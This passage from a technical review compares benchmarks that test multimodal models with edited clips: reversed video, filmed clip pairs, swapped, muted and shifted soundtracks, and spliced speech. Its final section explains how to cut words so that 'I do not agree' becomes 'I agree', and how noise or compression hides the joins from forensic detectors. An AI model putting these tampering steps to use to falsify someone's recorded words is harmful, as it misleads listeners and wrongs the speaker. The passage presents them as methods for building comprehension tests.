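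GPT-5 recognized only 16% of the reversed clips, so it can't have got both versions right for more than 16% of the pairs. A coin flip would get both right for 25%. But GPT-5 was correct about four times in five when it answered "backward", which it did roughly 40 times, compared with about three in five for GPT-4.1. This means GPT-5's answers depend on direction to some extent. Its lower accuracy may be due more to how rarely it answers "backward" than to difficulty telling the two directions apart.

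People also tend to answer "forward". In the original experiment, which included the back-and-forth movements, they were wrong on 39% of reversed clips and 9% of forward ones, so they answered "forward" on 65% of trials. This is reasonable because nearly every video people watch runs forward, which makes "forward" the better guess when a clip looks the same both ways. The tendency therefore doesn't prove that a viewer ignored the evidence. It is more telling if it persists when the evidence is clear. On the 212 clips without back-and-forth movement, people noticed four out of five reversals, while GPT-5 noticed about one in six.

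Matta and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 between two and 30 frames per second, and its accuracy stayed between 57.3% and 60.6%. At the highest rate it received the entire clip, so missing frames don't explain the low scores.

A habit of favoring one answer isn't the whole explanation either. Matta and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on 1,000 to 5,000 labelled clips, half of them reversed. After training, both models answered "backward" more often, but their accuracy stayed between 49.1% and 51.4%. However, the training left the image encoder unchanged, so it could not improve what the encoder extracted from the frames.

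More reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% with a small allowance for reasoning and 58.7% with a large one, and GPT-5 went from 57.8% to 56.4%. Matta and colleagues conclude that reasoning strengthens the existing bias, though with 424 trials, differences this small could easily be chance. One of their examples shows how reasoning could have this effect. In a reversed clip of an arm-wrestling match, one man's arm starts almost flat on the table and rises. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the match, described how such matches normally go, and concluded that the clip fitted that description. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly and, when asked to explain, replied that the arm had started near the table and moved up.

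GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, are the newest models in this comparison. When Matta and colleagues compared models by type of motion, the models had the most trouble with forward movement and falls, and the least with dividing material by hand.

### Choosing a description for a reversed clip

Researchers can also ask a model what happens in a reversed clip without mentioning playback. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) includes both kinds of question in its benchmark, AoTBench. In one part, models have to identify the direction of playback in 613 clips from two collections. Nearly all the open models gave the same answer for every clip, and scored 50.0% on one collection and 51.6% on the other. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and 54.0%.

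In another part, the model receives a clip and two captions, one for each direction, and picks the caption that fits. GPT-4o was correct 69.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 66.6%, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B had scored 50.0% and 51.6% on direction. Captions probably make the task easier because they describe the change to look for. Choosing between "wraps" and "unwraps" requires comparing early and late frames, while deciding whether the clip runs backwards also requires knowledge of which change is possible or usual. The task is harder with one caption and two clips, where GPT-4o scored 56.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 53.4%.

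AoTBench also has 1,800 questions from existing benchmarks, chosen because reversing the clip changed models' answers. Xue and colleagues gave three open models each question with the clip forward and then reversed, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/p̃ₖ), where pₖ is the probability of option k with the forward clip and p̃ₖ is its probability with the reversed one. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and about 1.15 if the probabilities of two options go from 90% and 10% to 20% and 80%. They kept the questions with the highest values.

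This is an easy way to find questions that depend on direction, but it makes the models' scores hard to compare. The selection dropped any question that all three models answered correctly, which lowers the scores of those three in particular. They scored 46 to 50% on the final set, where guessing gets 39.3%, while GPT-4o, which was not used in the selection, scored 67.8%. The method also misses questions that depend on direction if all three models ignore direction, and those questions would be the most revealing.

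Xue and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for responding differently to a clip and its reverse. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 50.0% to 69.1% on one set of direction questions and from 51.6% to 72.6% on the other. The same model had stayed at chance after Matta and colleagues fine-tuned it, so a score at chance doesn't mean that a model cannot extract direction from its frames. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 1.4 and 3.2 points from the same reinforcement learning.

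Free descriptions are a stricter test than captions because they give no hint that direction matters. REVEAL, by Sethuraman and colleagues, includes a clip of a burning candle played backwards, so that the candle grows. In the example shown, the model described the candle as melting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano both reported nothing unusual in a reversed clip of water being poured into a cup, even though one of the prompts mentioned "reverse motion".

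How often this happens is unclear, because the detection scores in the previous section combine reversed clips with the other temporal edits. Sethuraman and colleagues also built 1,300 pairs of forward and reversed clips, mainly to examine a model's internal activations. They chose processes including melting and pouring, where a reversal is obvious, and opening and closing, where the reversed clip may look normal.

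### Pairs found in existing footage

Zhang and colleagues object to reversed clips because many of them show events that cannot happen, such as water rising into a jug. A model's training videos contain almost nothing like this, so its errors on reversed clips may reveal little about how it handles ordinary footage. For Vinoground, they looked for natural videos that showed the same events in opposite orders.

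Zhang and colleagues first used GPT-4 to write pairs of captions that used exactly the same words in a different order, such as "a man waves at a woman before he talks to her" and "a man talks to a woman before he waves at her". To find matching videos, a search program compared each caption with 45,000 existing descriptions of 9,000 short videos and returned the 20 closest. The researchers checked these by hand and searched YouTube if none fitted. Of the 500 pairs, 257 concern the order of actions, 160 a change in an object (such as water turning into ice, or ice into water) and 83 a change of camera view.

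People choose correctly in about 90% of these pairs. In the scores Xue and colleagues list, GPT-4o picked the right caption for both videos in 54.0% of pairs and the right video for both captions in 38.2%. Guessing gives 25% on each task. GPT-4o got both tasks right in 24.6% of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a 2024 model, scored 35.8%, 22.6% and 10.2% respectively.

The two captions in a Vinoground pair use the same words, but the videos usually show different people in different places, so a single frame could sometimes show which caption fits. For example, a tray in a freezer suggests water turning into ice, and a glass on a sunny table suggests ice turning into water. The paired clips in *Minimal Video Pairs*, by Krojer and colleagues, look more alike.

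### Pairs filmed for the purpose

TimeBlind, by Li and colleagues, gets closer still by having people film most of the pairs from written descriptions. GPT-5 first drafted two scene descriptions and two questions for each pair, with instructions to make the scenes look nearly identical in any still frame. Ten people then filmed the scenes. For other pairs, annotators either searched YouTube, using two parts of the same video where possible, or built the scene in simulation software such as Unity, which controls the timing exactly. Reviewers kept a pair only if two of them approved every part of it.

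About a third of the 600 instances in the finished set concern which event takes place, such as a door opening or closing. Another third concern how it takes place, for example quickly or slowly. The rest concern how events relate, such as whether the first or the second press of a switch turned off the light. This last group covers all 13 ways two time intervals can be arranged, from one ending before the other starts to both starting and ending together. Reversal alone could not produce all of these contrasts, because an event that happens entirely during another still does so when the clip runs backwards.

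People answered all four trials correctly in 98.2% of instances. Li and colleagues gave the four trials to different people, so nobody could compare the clips. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 48.2% at one frame per second, and GPT-5 scored 46.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At five frames per second, they scored 56.2% and 51.0%. Molmo2, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 31.2% at one frame per second, while Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion, scored 25.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.6%.

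GPT-5 drafted the questions, which might have given it an advantage. To check, Li and colleagues collected 50 instances written by people. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on these and Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.0%. Both scores were slightly higher than on the main set, so there is no sign that GPT-5 benefited from drafting the questions.

Shuffling the frames cut GPT-5's score on TimeBlind from 46.3% to 3.0%, and its accuracy on single questions fell to 49.6%. Its correct answers on TimeBlind clearly depend on frame order, whereas shuffling made little difference on most of the older benchmarks in the previous section.

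Losing the frame order should not by itself lower the score to 3.0%, because a shuffled clip keeps some cues that a model could use to solve some instances. A long hold still fills more frames than a brief one, and a broad wave still reaches further than a slight one. Shuffling may have hurt GPT-5's performance in other ways, or GPT-5 may have defaulted to the same answer, which scores below chance under this rule.

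### Which kinds of motion cause most trouble

Models do worst on questions about how an event takes place. GPT-5 got 32.4% of these instances right, compared with 58.3% of those about which event took place. Gemini 3 Pro got 37.3% and 49.5%, respectively. The instance counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| What differs between the clips | Instances | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
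|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (fast or slow) | 28 | 21.4% | 57.1% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Force (gentle or forceful) | 18 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Size of the movement | 24 | 25.0% | 45.8% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Direction (such as left or right) | 70 | 40.0% | 24.3% | 27.1% | 20.0% |
| Duration (long or brief) | 28 | 42.9% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Repetition (such as twice or three times) | 36 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 19.4% | 13.9% |

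Li and colleagues conclude that current models are systematically weak on low-level physical properties such as speed and force. GPT-5 and the two open models did score lowest on these properties, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.1% on speed, above its overall score, and did worst on direction and repetition. Some of the counts are also very small. Of the 18 force instances, GPT-5 solved three and Gemini 3 Pro nine.

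Gemini 3 Pro's most surprising low score is on direction, which has the most instances (70). Its 24.3% is no better than the 25% expected from one arbitrary verdict per clip. Sparse sampling is a weak explanation, because two frames are enough to show that someone has moved from left to right. It is a more plausible explanation for errors on speed, because a quick movement can fall between two sampled frames.

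### Exact matching or natural appearance

Reversing a clip changes only the order of its frames. The people, lighting and camera angle stay the same, so only the order can explain a change in the model's answer. However, some reversed clips look impossible. A model may fail on these because it has never processed anything similar, or pass because it detects that the clip is odd without identifying what happens in it.

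Filmed pairs avoid both problems, but the two takes also differ slightly in ways other than the motion. To test whether these differences matter, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores on the most similar 30% of pairs (45.6%) and the least similar 30% (47.8%). The gap is too small to suggest that GPT-5 relied on these differences. The artificial look of simulated pairs may matter more for some models. GPT-5 scored 39.1% on simulated pairs and 47.4% on filmed ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.3% and 48.6%. But if the questions about simulated pairs cover different kinds of motion, that alone could explain GPT-5's lower score on them.

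Zhang and colleagues say that models do much better on the reversed or joined clips of an earlier benchmark, TempCompass, than on natural pairs. Xue and colleagues list caption-choice scores for both reversed clips and Vinoground, which allows a rough comparison on other material. The reversed clips have only a score per clip, but squaring it gives the share of pairs a model would get entirely right if its errors on the two clips were independent.

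| | Reversed clips: right caption | Reversed clips: both right, if errors are independent | Natural pairs: both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 48% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 44% | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.4% | 39% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.9% | 35% | 35.8% |

The last two columns are close for every model, and the models rank in the same order in both. The events and captions differ between the two sets, so this can't rule out an effect of unnatural footage. But it suggests that reversed clips were about as hard for these models as natural ones when the question was what happens in the clip rather than which way it is playing.

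Some events, such as a drawer sliding open or someone switching on a lamp, still look ordinary when the clip runs backwards. Reversing these clips changes the answer to a question about what happens while keeping the same frames. The clips are useless for questions about the direction of playback, because a viewer cannot tell which version is the original.

Reversing a clip changes the direction and order of events but not their speed, so a door that someone slams shut flies open just as fast in reverse. An editor can change speed by altering the playback rate, as TempCompass does. Testers generally need a second take or a simulation to contrast a gentle push with a forceful one, or a slight wave with a broad one, because these differences are hard to produce by rearranging existing frames.

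## Swapped, muted and delayed soundtracks

An editor can also change a video's soundtrack without altering any frames. The picture then suggests a different answer to a question about sound than the soundtrack supports. Wen and colleagues muted their videos of accidents and made two other edits of this kind for a test they call THUD (Temporal and Hallucination Unmasking Diagnostics).

A video is a pair v = (x, a), where x is the frames and a is the soundtrack. Each edit keeps x and changes a.

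| Edit | New clip | What it tests | Example: a man hits the ground at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | (x, a′), with a′ from another video | Does the sound fit its apparent source? | He falls to the sound of someone playing tennis |
| Mute | (x, ∅) | Is there any sound? | He falls in silence |
| Shift | (x, a⁺ᐃ), with the sound moved by Δ seconds | Does the sound come at the right time? | The thud comes at 3 or 7 seconds |

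A positive Δ delays the sound, and a negative one makes it play early. For each video, THUD has one copy with the sound delayed and one with it early, both by about two seconds.

Some questions also have the same answer after an edit, so testers can use them as controls. Delaying a thud by two seconds doesn't change the answer to "what do you hear?", and none of the three edits changes the answer to "what do you see?"

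### THUD's results for six models

For the mute test, Wen and colleagues asked each model to describe the audio. For the swap test, they asked it to describe what it saw and heard, without hinting that anything might be wrong. For the shift test, they asked whether the sound and picture were in sync and, if not, which came first and by how much. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the replies into categories. The table gives the share of correct replies, as published in May 2026.

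| Model | Timing: original | Timing: shifted | Any sound: original | Any sound: muted | Fit: original | Fit: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9% | 46.5% | 100.0% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8% | 13.7% | 100.0% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 35.9% | 26.8% | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0% | 1.4% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
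| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.2% | 20.1% | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9% | 9.9% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |

Most of these percentages match whole-number counts out of 142 videos, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

On muted clips, Ming-Omni was the only model to report silence more than half the time. The other five scored between 0% and 19.0%. The models hardly ever reported silence when there was sound, so Nemotron's score of 66.2% on the original clips probably comes from replies that described only the picture, which GPT-5.4 put in a separate category.

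A reply counted as correct on a swapped clip only if it indicated that the sound and picture did not belong together. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.6% on the original clips and 18.3% on the swapped ones, so it flagged the mismatch in 18.3% of swapped clips but may have described the new sound correctly more often. For example, a model might reply, "A man trips over some boards. I hear a tennis match." Both sentences are accurate, but the reply doesn't mention a mismatch, and GPT-5.4, which judged the replies, had instructions to treat ambiguous ones as acceptance of the soundtrack. A model that never reports a mismatch would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the swaps, close to MiniCPM-o's 95.8% and 4.9%. Wen and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how often a person given the same neutral prompt would mention the mismatch.

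They summarise each model by its average drop from original to edited clips, and treat a large drop as a sign of shortcuts. This measure favours models that do badly on the originals. Nemotron has the smallest average drop, 46.6 points, compared with 56.8 for Gemini. This is largely because it started at 66.2% rather than 100% on the presence of sound, so its score there could not fall as far. Nemotron scored lower than Gemini on both shifted and muted clips.

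### A fixed answer to the timing question

Qwen3-Omni classified all of the original timing clips as synchronised, but also 98% of the shifted ones. Its 100% score on the original clips, the highest of the six models, therefore came from giving almost every clip the same answer, not from comparing sound with picture.

The overall scores lead to the same conclusion. The test has one delayed and one early copy of every original, so a model that always answers "in step" is right one time in three. Qwen3-Omni's average across the three conditions is (100 + 1.4 + 1.4)/3 = 34.3%, which matches the overall score Wen and colleagues publish. The same calculation gives 49.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37.1% for MiniCPM-o and between 29% and 32% for the other three. Only Gemini is clearly above one third, although three other models beat it on the original clips and a fourth came within a point of it.

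A model that perceives timing imprecisely would miss small offsets and catch large ones, while a model that always gives the same answer would score the same at every offset. Wen and colleagues tested for this difference by varying the size of the offset in videos from another collection, VGGSound Sync. Gemini did better as the offset grew, but Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o failed at every size, including offsets that should have been easy to notice. The same check is useful for any edit whose strength can be varied.

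Gemini is still poor at detecting offsets. It reported an offset in 45% of the unshifted clips and about two thirds of the shifted ones, and when it correctly reported an offset, it got the direction right about 70% of the time. Nemotron and Ming-Omni did not give the same answer every time, as Qwen3-Omni did, but they reported offsets at least as often in unshifted clips as in shifted ones, so their reports were no help in identifying the shifted clips.

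### Training on shifts alone

Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Omni on pairs of original and shifted videos, mixed with general video material. Its overall timing score rose from 34.3% to 83.1%, and its score on VGGSound Sync rose from 36.8% to 56.4%. The model could evidently learn to compare audio and video, but its scores on muted and swapped clips barely improved until the researchers added examples of those edits.

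A likely reason is that every shifted training clip has a sound that belongs to the event on screen. A model can learn to compare their timing while still assuming that a sound is present and that it matches the event. Wen and colleagues conclude that timing, presence and fit are separate weaknesses, so a good score on one edit is no evidence of how a model handles the other two.

### Choosing the other soundtrack

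Swapping a soundtrack requires choosing a replacement, while muting requires no such choice and shifting requires only an offset. A careless replacement can leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, if the editor replaces the sound of a man falling with the sound from another clip of a man falling, the correct answer to "what do you hear?" may still be a thud.

The April 2026 study *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* describes an automatic method that compares written captions:

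1. The researchers took clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips in which each soundtrack has five captions written by people. GPT-4.1 wrote a caption for each picture, and the researchers corrected these where necessary.
2. They used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, on every caption. They averaged the five lists for each soundtrack.
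3. They calculated the cosine similarity between every picture and every soundtrack. This number is higher when the captions have more in common.
4. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment, to give each video a soundtrack in such a way that the total similarity was as low as possible.
5. They kept the 250 pairs with the lowest similarity, at about 0.498, and replaced the soundtracks.

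Without the one-to-one rule in the fourth step, a few unusual soundtracks could be chosen as the least similar match for hundreds of videos. The test would then mostly measure how well models recognise those few sounds.

In the study's printed example, a black bird sits on a wire with its beak open. The original soundtrack has whistling and birdsong, and the new one has a man talking, running water and tapping. Nothing in the picture suggests these new sounds, so a model that describes them must have taken them from the soundtrack. But the combination is still possible, since a man could be talking behind the camera. The method is therefore better suited to testing which sounds a model detects than whether it can judge if sound and picture belong together.

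The method also has the weakness that it compares the new soundtrack with the picture but not with the old soundtrack. If a clip of an empty road originally had a man talking off-screen, its new soundtrack could be another man talking, and the correct answer would hardly change. Comparing the captions of the two soundtracks would catch such cases.

The study scored how well a model's description of these clips matched human captions of the soundtrack that was playing. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on ordinary clips and 23% on swapped ones. One swapped clip shows a helicopter over a city, with a crying baby and a talking child on the soundtrack. The model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct" and mentioned a child speaking in the background, so it included part of the real soundtrack but added a sound from the picture. The score penalises both missed and invented sounds, so the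 drop doesn't show how much each contributed. The study's layer-by-layer analysis examines where the missed sounds are lost.

Other researchers choose less extreme replacement soundtracks. Wen and colleagues kept soundtracks that sounded plausible but didn't fit the event, and rejected those that were obviously unrelated to the video or too close to the original. For their training clips, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, compared pictures and sounds directly instead of using captions. They used a model that represents both in the same numerical form, then sorted the swaps into high and low similarity. For their test clips, they had a language model rank candidate soundtracks to find plausible mismatches.

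Swapping in a very different soundtrack makes the answer key more reliable, but a model may detect the mismatch without identifying the sound. A similar soundtrack makes the test harder and the key less certain. Because this choice affects difficulty, swap scores from two benchmarks can differ even if the models are equally good.

### AVHBench and the objection to it

AVHBench, an older benchmark, uses yes/no questions about either the audio or the video when the other may be misleading. For example, a video might show a police car with its siren off, and the question is whether the siren is making a sound. Researchers often use the benchmark to measure how readily a model reports sounds it infers from the picture.

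The April study argues that the video doesn't mislead models enough. It reports that a model, which it does not name, answered 75.6% of the questions about sound correctly with both audio and video, and 73.0% with the video removed. If the video were leading the model to wrong answers, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly.

When Baid and colleagues gave a model more frames, its accuracy on the same kind of AVHBench question fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. They present this 2.8-point drop as evidence that the picture overrides the sound, whereas the other team treats a 2.6-point change in the opposite direction as negligible.

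Neither difference in accuracy shows how much the video affects the model's answers, because accuracy combines two kinds of error. The precision and recall that Baid and colleagues report for Video-LLaMA2, an open model with seven billion parameters, imply that it accepted about 41% of the sounds that were absent and missed about 12% of those that were present. If removing the video lowered the first rate by 10 percentage points and raised the second by 15, accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, even though the video had a large effect on both rates. The April study's comparison would be much more informative if it gave the two error rates separately.

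Other models make different mistakes on the same questions. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni that was right about only 49.1% of the audible objects, so missed sounds made up a large part of its errors on a task meant to detect invented ones. They also list baselines from five other papers for models built on Qwen2.5-Omni, which range from 66.7% to 77.4% on this task. That spread is about four times the difference in dispute between the April study and Baid and colleagues.

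The objection is therefore right that AVHBench's average accuracy is weak evidence of visual dominance, but the picture may still influence the answers.

### One instrument missing

Muting one instrument in a group performance is a subtler edit than muting everything, because the other instruments are still audible. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made this edit for AV-ConfuseBench, introduced in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*. The benchmark has 39 videos and 73 questions, such as whether there is a cello sound in a clip whose cello was muted. The correct answer was always "no", and the researchers even told the model in the prompt that some instrument was missing.

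| Model | Correct ("no") |
|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2-7B | 2.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni-7B | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% |

The paper's text gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate as about 38%, but its table implies 31.5%, or 23 of 73 questions.

The correct answer is always "no" for the muted videos, so these questions are only half of a paired test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead could come from better hearing or from a stronger tendency to answer "no" after the warning in the prompt. Asking the same question about the unmuted video would help separate these explanations, since a model that answers "no" because of the warning would also do so when the cello is audible.

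The open models' scores are harder to explain away, because these models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time despite the warning. But the test can't show that seeing the instrument caused these answers, because a model might answer "yes" to any question of the form "Is there a ... sound?" Asking about an instrument that is neither visible nor audible would test for this. The edited audio also needs checking, since removing one instrument from a mixed recording can leave traces of it.

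In the other half of AV-ConfuseBench, Ye and colleagues replaced the sound of 20 videos with each of five sounds (wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill and thunder), making 100 clips. They asked models to describe the picture and the sound, and had a language model rate each part of the description from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 4.32 for the picture and 1.02 for the sound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.66 and 2.83. Using the same five sounds on every video is a good design because a model that describes the drill in one clip but misses it in another can evidently recognize a drill. But interpreting the gap between 4.32 and 1.02 requires the scores on the original videos, where sound may also be harder to describe than the picture.

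### Crossing two pictures with two soundtracks

A single swap shows whether the answer changes, but not how much the picture and the sound each contribute to it. In their September 2026 study, Ma and Lin measure both contributions by taking two clips that have different answers to the same question and testing all four combinations of picture and sound. For the question "Is there a cello sound?", one clip might have a cello and the other a trumpet.

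For each combination, they record the margin m = ln p(yes) − ln p(no), where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. The margin measures how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no". The table uses invented numbers for two imaginary models.

| Picture | Sound | Correct answer | Margin, model that uses only the sound | Margin, model that uses both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | yes | +2 | +3 |
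| Cello | Trumpet | no | −2 | +1 |
| Trumpet | Cello | yes | +2 | +1 |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | no | −2 | −1 |

The effect of the sound is the average change in the margin when the trumpet sound becomes a cello sound and the picture stays the same. With either picture, this change is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second. The effect of the picture is the average change in the margin when the trumpet picture becomes a cello picture and the sound stays the same. It is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

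Ma and Lin then calculate the picture's share of the total effect, which they call the Shortcut Index: |picture effect| / (|sound effect| + |picture effect|). For a question about sound, the index should be 0. The second model in the table has an index of 0.5. It also leans towards "yes" by 1 in every row, which distorts its accuracy but not its index, because the subtraction removes the lean.

They applied this to yes/no questions from a collection of music videos, using two open models from 2025.

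| | Sound questions: effect of sound | Sound questions: effect of picture | Picture questions: effect of sound | Picture questions: effect of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 5.01 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 7.10 |

An effect of 1.64 multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by about five. On sound questions, changing the picture moved the answer about as much as changing the sound, although the picture should have had no effect. Ma and Lin calculate the index for each question and then average, which gives 0.478 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.554 for MiniCPM-o.

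The picture's effect was three to four times as large for questions about the picture as for questions about sound, while the sound's effect was about the same for both. These models seem to put more weight on the picture when asked about it, but don't do the same for sound. The exact ratios are uncertain because the picture questions came from only 27 groups, compared with 65 for sound, and the two sets of questions differ in content.

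Ma and Lin also trained models on the four combinations, with the correct answer following the soundtrack for sound questions and the picture for picture questions. On held-out questions, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224. As a control, they trained another version to label swapped clips as mismatched. Its index stayed about twice as high as that of an otherwise identical version trained on the correct answers, and it answered "mismatch" to yes-or-no questions about a third of the conflicting clips. Learning to notice that a clip is inconsistent is therefore different from learning to answer from the sound, which is another reason for caution about THUD's swap scores.

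### When models favour vision, and when they don't

Researchers often describe these results as visual dominance. The best support comes from tests in which the same model describes both the sound and the picture of clips where the two conflict. Baid and colleagues asked Video-LLaMA2 for both descriptions on 400 original clips and 400 with swapped soundtracks. They scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a description shares with a reference and gives more weight to distinctive ones. The references for sound described the soundtrack that was playing. Swapping the soundtracks hurt only the descriptions of sound, whose score fell from 27.9 to 13.1, while the score for the picture rose slightly from 28.5 to 29.7.

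This fits Ma and Lin's measurements, although they found that sound affects answers about the picture. An effect of 1.4 or 1.6 rarely changes an answer when the picture has an effect of 5 or 7 in the other direction.

But models that take both streams need not favour vision. In *Listening Without Looking*, Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested LAVCap, a specialised model that captions clips with sound. They swapped or blanked the audio or the video and compared the new captions with the references for the original clips. In the table, the middle column is for LAVCap trained on AudioCaps, whose captions mainly describe sound. The right-hand column is for a version they trained and tested on captions that describe both streams. CIDEr is on a smaller scale here, so 0.805 is equivalent to 80.5 above.

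| Input | Captions of the sound | Captions of both streams |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Another clip's picture | 0.566 | 0.049 |
| Another clip's soundtrack | 0.140 | 0.137 |
| Black picture | 0.685 | 0.018 |
| Silence | 0.333 | 0.141 |

In sound captioning, changing the soundtrack lowered LAVCap's score by 83%, and changing the picture lowered it by 30%. Ishikawa and colleagues call this a strong bias towards sound. The task requires much of that bias, because a correct description of the new soundtrack will no longer match the old reference. The 30% drop does reflect an error, since a different picture should not change a description of the sound. Half of that drop occurs even with a black picture, which only removes information. The other half appears only when the picture is wrong, so the wrong picture can mislead even a model that relies mainly on sound.

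When the captions describe both streams, the preference reverses. Swapping in another clip's picture lowers the score by 93%, compared with 79% for another clip's soundtrack. Ishikawa and colleagues describe this version as more balanced, although by these scores it now depends somewhat more on the picture. The architecture stayed the same, but the captions used for training and scoring changed. Neither LAVCap result shows how a general assistant such as Gemini would behave, but together they suggest that a model's preference for one stream depends heavily on what its training captions describe, and that the measured preference also depends on what the test requires.

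## Spliced speech: changing the words that are spoken

Swapping a soundtrack changes every sound in a clip, but cutting less than half a second of speech can be enough to change the correct answer. If a speaker says "I do not agree" and an editor cuts "do not", the recording becomes "I agree". The answer to "Does the speaker consent?" changes from "no" to "yes", while the voice, the room and the other words stay the same.

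This example comes from audio forensics, the examination of recordings for signs of tampering. *Point to the Hidden* (Moussa, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show how easily a splice can reverse a statement. The forensic literature describes the editing methods in detail, but it is about detecting edits rather than testing comprehension. A forensic detector should label the shortened recording "edited", whereas a model taking a comprehension test should answer "yes, the speaker consents".

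### Cutting the words

Suppose the speaker says "I" from 0.20 to 0.32 seconds, "do" until 0.45, "not" until 0.70 and "agree" until 1.15. The edit takes four steps:

1. Find the word boundaries. A program called a forced aligner takes the recording and its transcript and estimates when each word starts and ends. People run words together, so there is rarely a silence to cut in, and the editor has to check the times by ear. If the cut ends slightly too early, the "t" of "not" remains in front of "agree".
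2. Remove the sound between 0.32 and 0.70 seconds and join the two remaining pieces.
3. Match loudness and background. Both pieces come from the same recording, so they usually match already. But if a car was passing, its noise will jump at the join.
4. Blend the join. Over about a hundredth of a second, the editor fades out the first piece while fading in the second. If a and b are the two signals and w rises from 0 to 1, the result is (1 − w)a + wb. This prevents a click.

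Cutting only "not" would leave "I do agree", which also reverses the answer. The result may sound odd, though, because speakers tend to stress "not" in "I do not agree" but normally stress "do" in "I do agree".

Adding noise to a spliced recording or saving it in a compressed format such as MP3 makes the joins harder to find. Moussa and colleagues tested detectors on noisy, compressed recordings with up to five joins, and the best detector found about 57% of the joins to the nearest half-second. A tester who hides joins this way has to process the original recording in the same way, or the two clips will differ in more than their words.

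In a test built only from such deletions, the edited clip is always the shorter one in its pair. If every edit removes a "not", the correct answer for that clip is always "yes". A model could then score well by responding to the clip's length or the splice, so the test also needs edits that turn "I agree" into "I do not agree".

### Where new words come from

Adding words requires new sound. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ways to produce it, which are the first three in the table. The fourth doesn't use splicing.

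| Method | How "I agree" becomes "I do not agree" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | The editor copies "do not" from elsewhere in the speaker's recordings | Pitch, room sound or background may jump at the joins |
| Synthetic insert | A speech synthesiser produces "do not" in the speaker's voice, and the editor splices it in | The joins remain, and part of the clip is now artificial |
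| Regenerated gap | A model receives the sound on both sides of the gap and generates the missing words to fit | The process may alter the rest of the recording |
| Whole-sentence synthesis | A synthesiser produces both sentences from scratch | Neither clip is a real recording |

Regeneration gives the smoothest result because the model accounts for the pitch, pace and background on both sides of the gap. Some of these systems use a neural codec, a program that compresses sound into tokens and then reconstructs it. The model predicts tokens only for the gap, but according to the survey, the codec often reconstructs the entire recording. In that case, the sound of "I" and "agree" also changes slightly. Passing the original through the same codec restores the match between the two clips.

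Huang, Au and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *AV-FABLE*, a forensic benchmark of long videos, some with replaced speech. They check the loudness at each join and put every edited video and its unedited version through the same cropping, reinsertion and export steps. Classifiers that used only file metadata could then hardly tell the two apart, scoring at most 54.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100.

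A speech recogniser can confirm that the new clip contains "I do not agree". The survey warns that this is not enough, because an edit can have the right words but the wrong voice, rhythm or background. It recommends evaluating the edited and unedited portions separately.

Cutting the real recording is the best way to remove words, since everything left in the clip is original. Regeneration is a good option for adding words if the original goes through the same processing. Synthesizing the whole sentence for both clips makes them equally artificial and leaves no joins, so it suits tests that don't depend on a particular recording.

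### Lips that still form the old words

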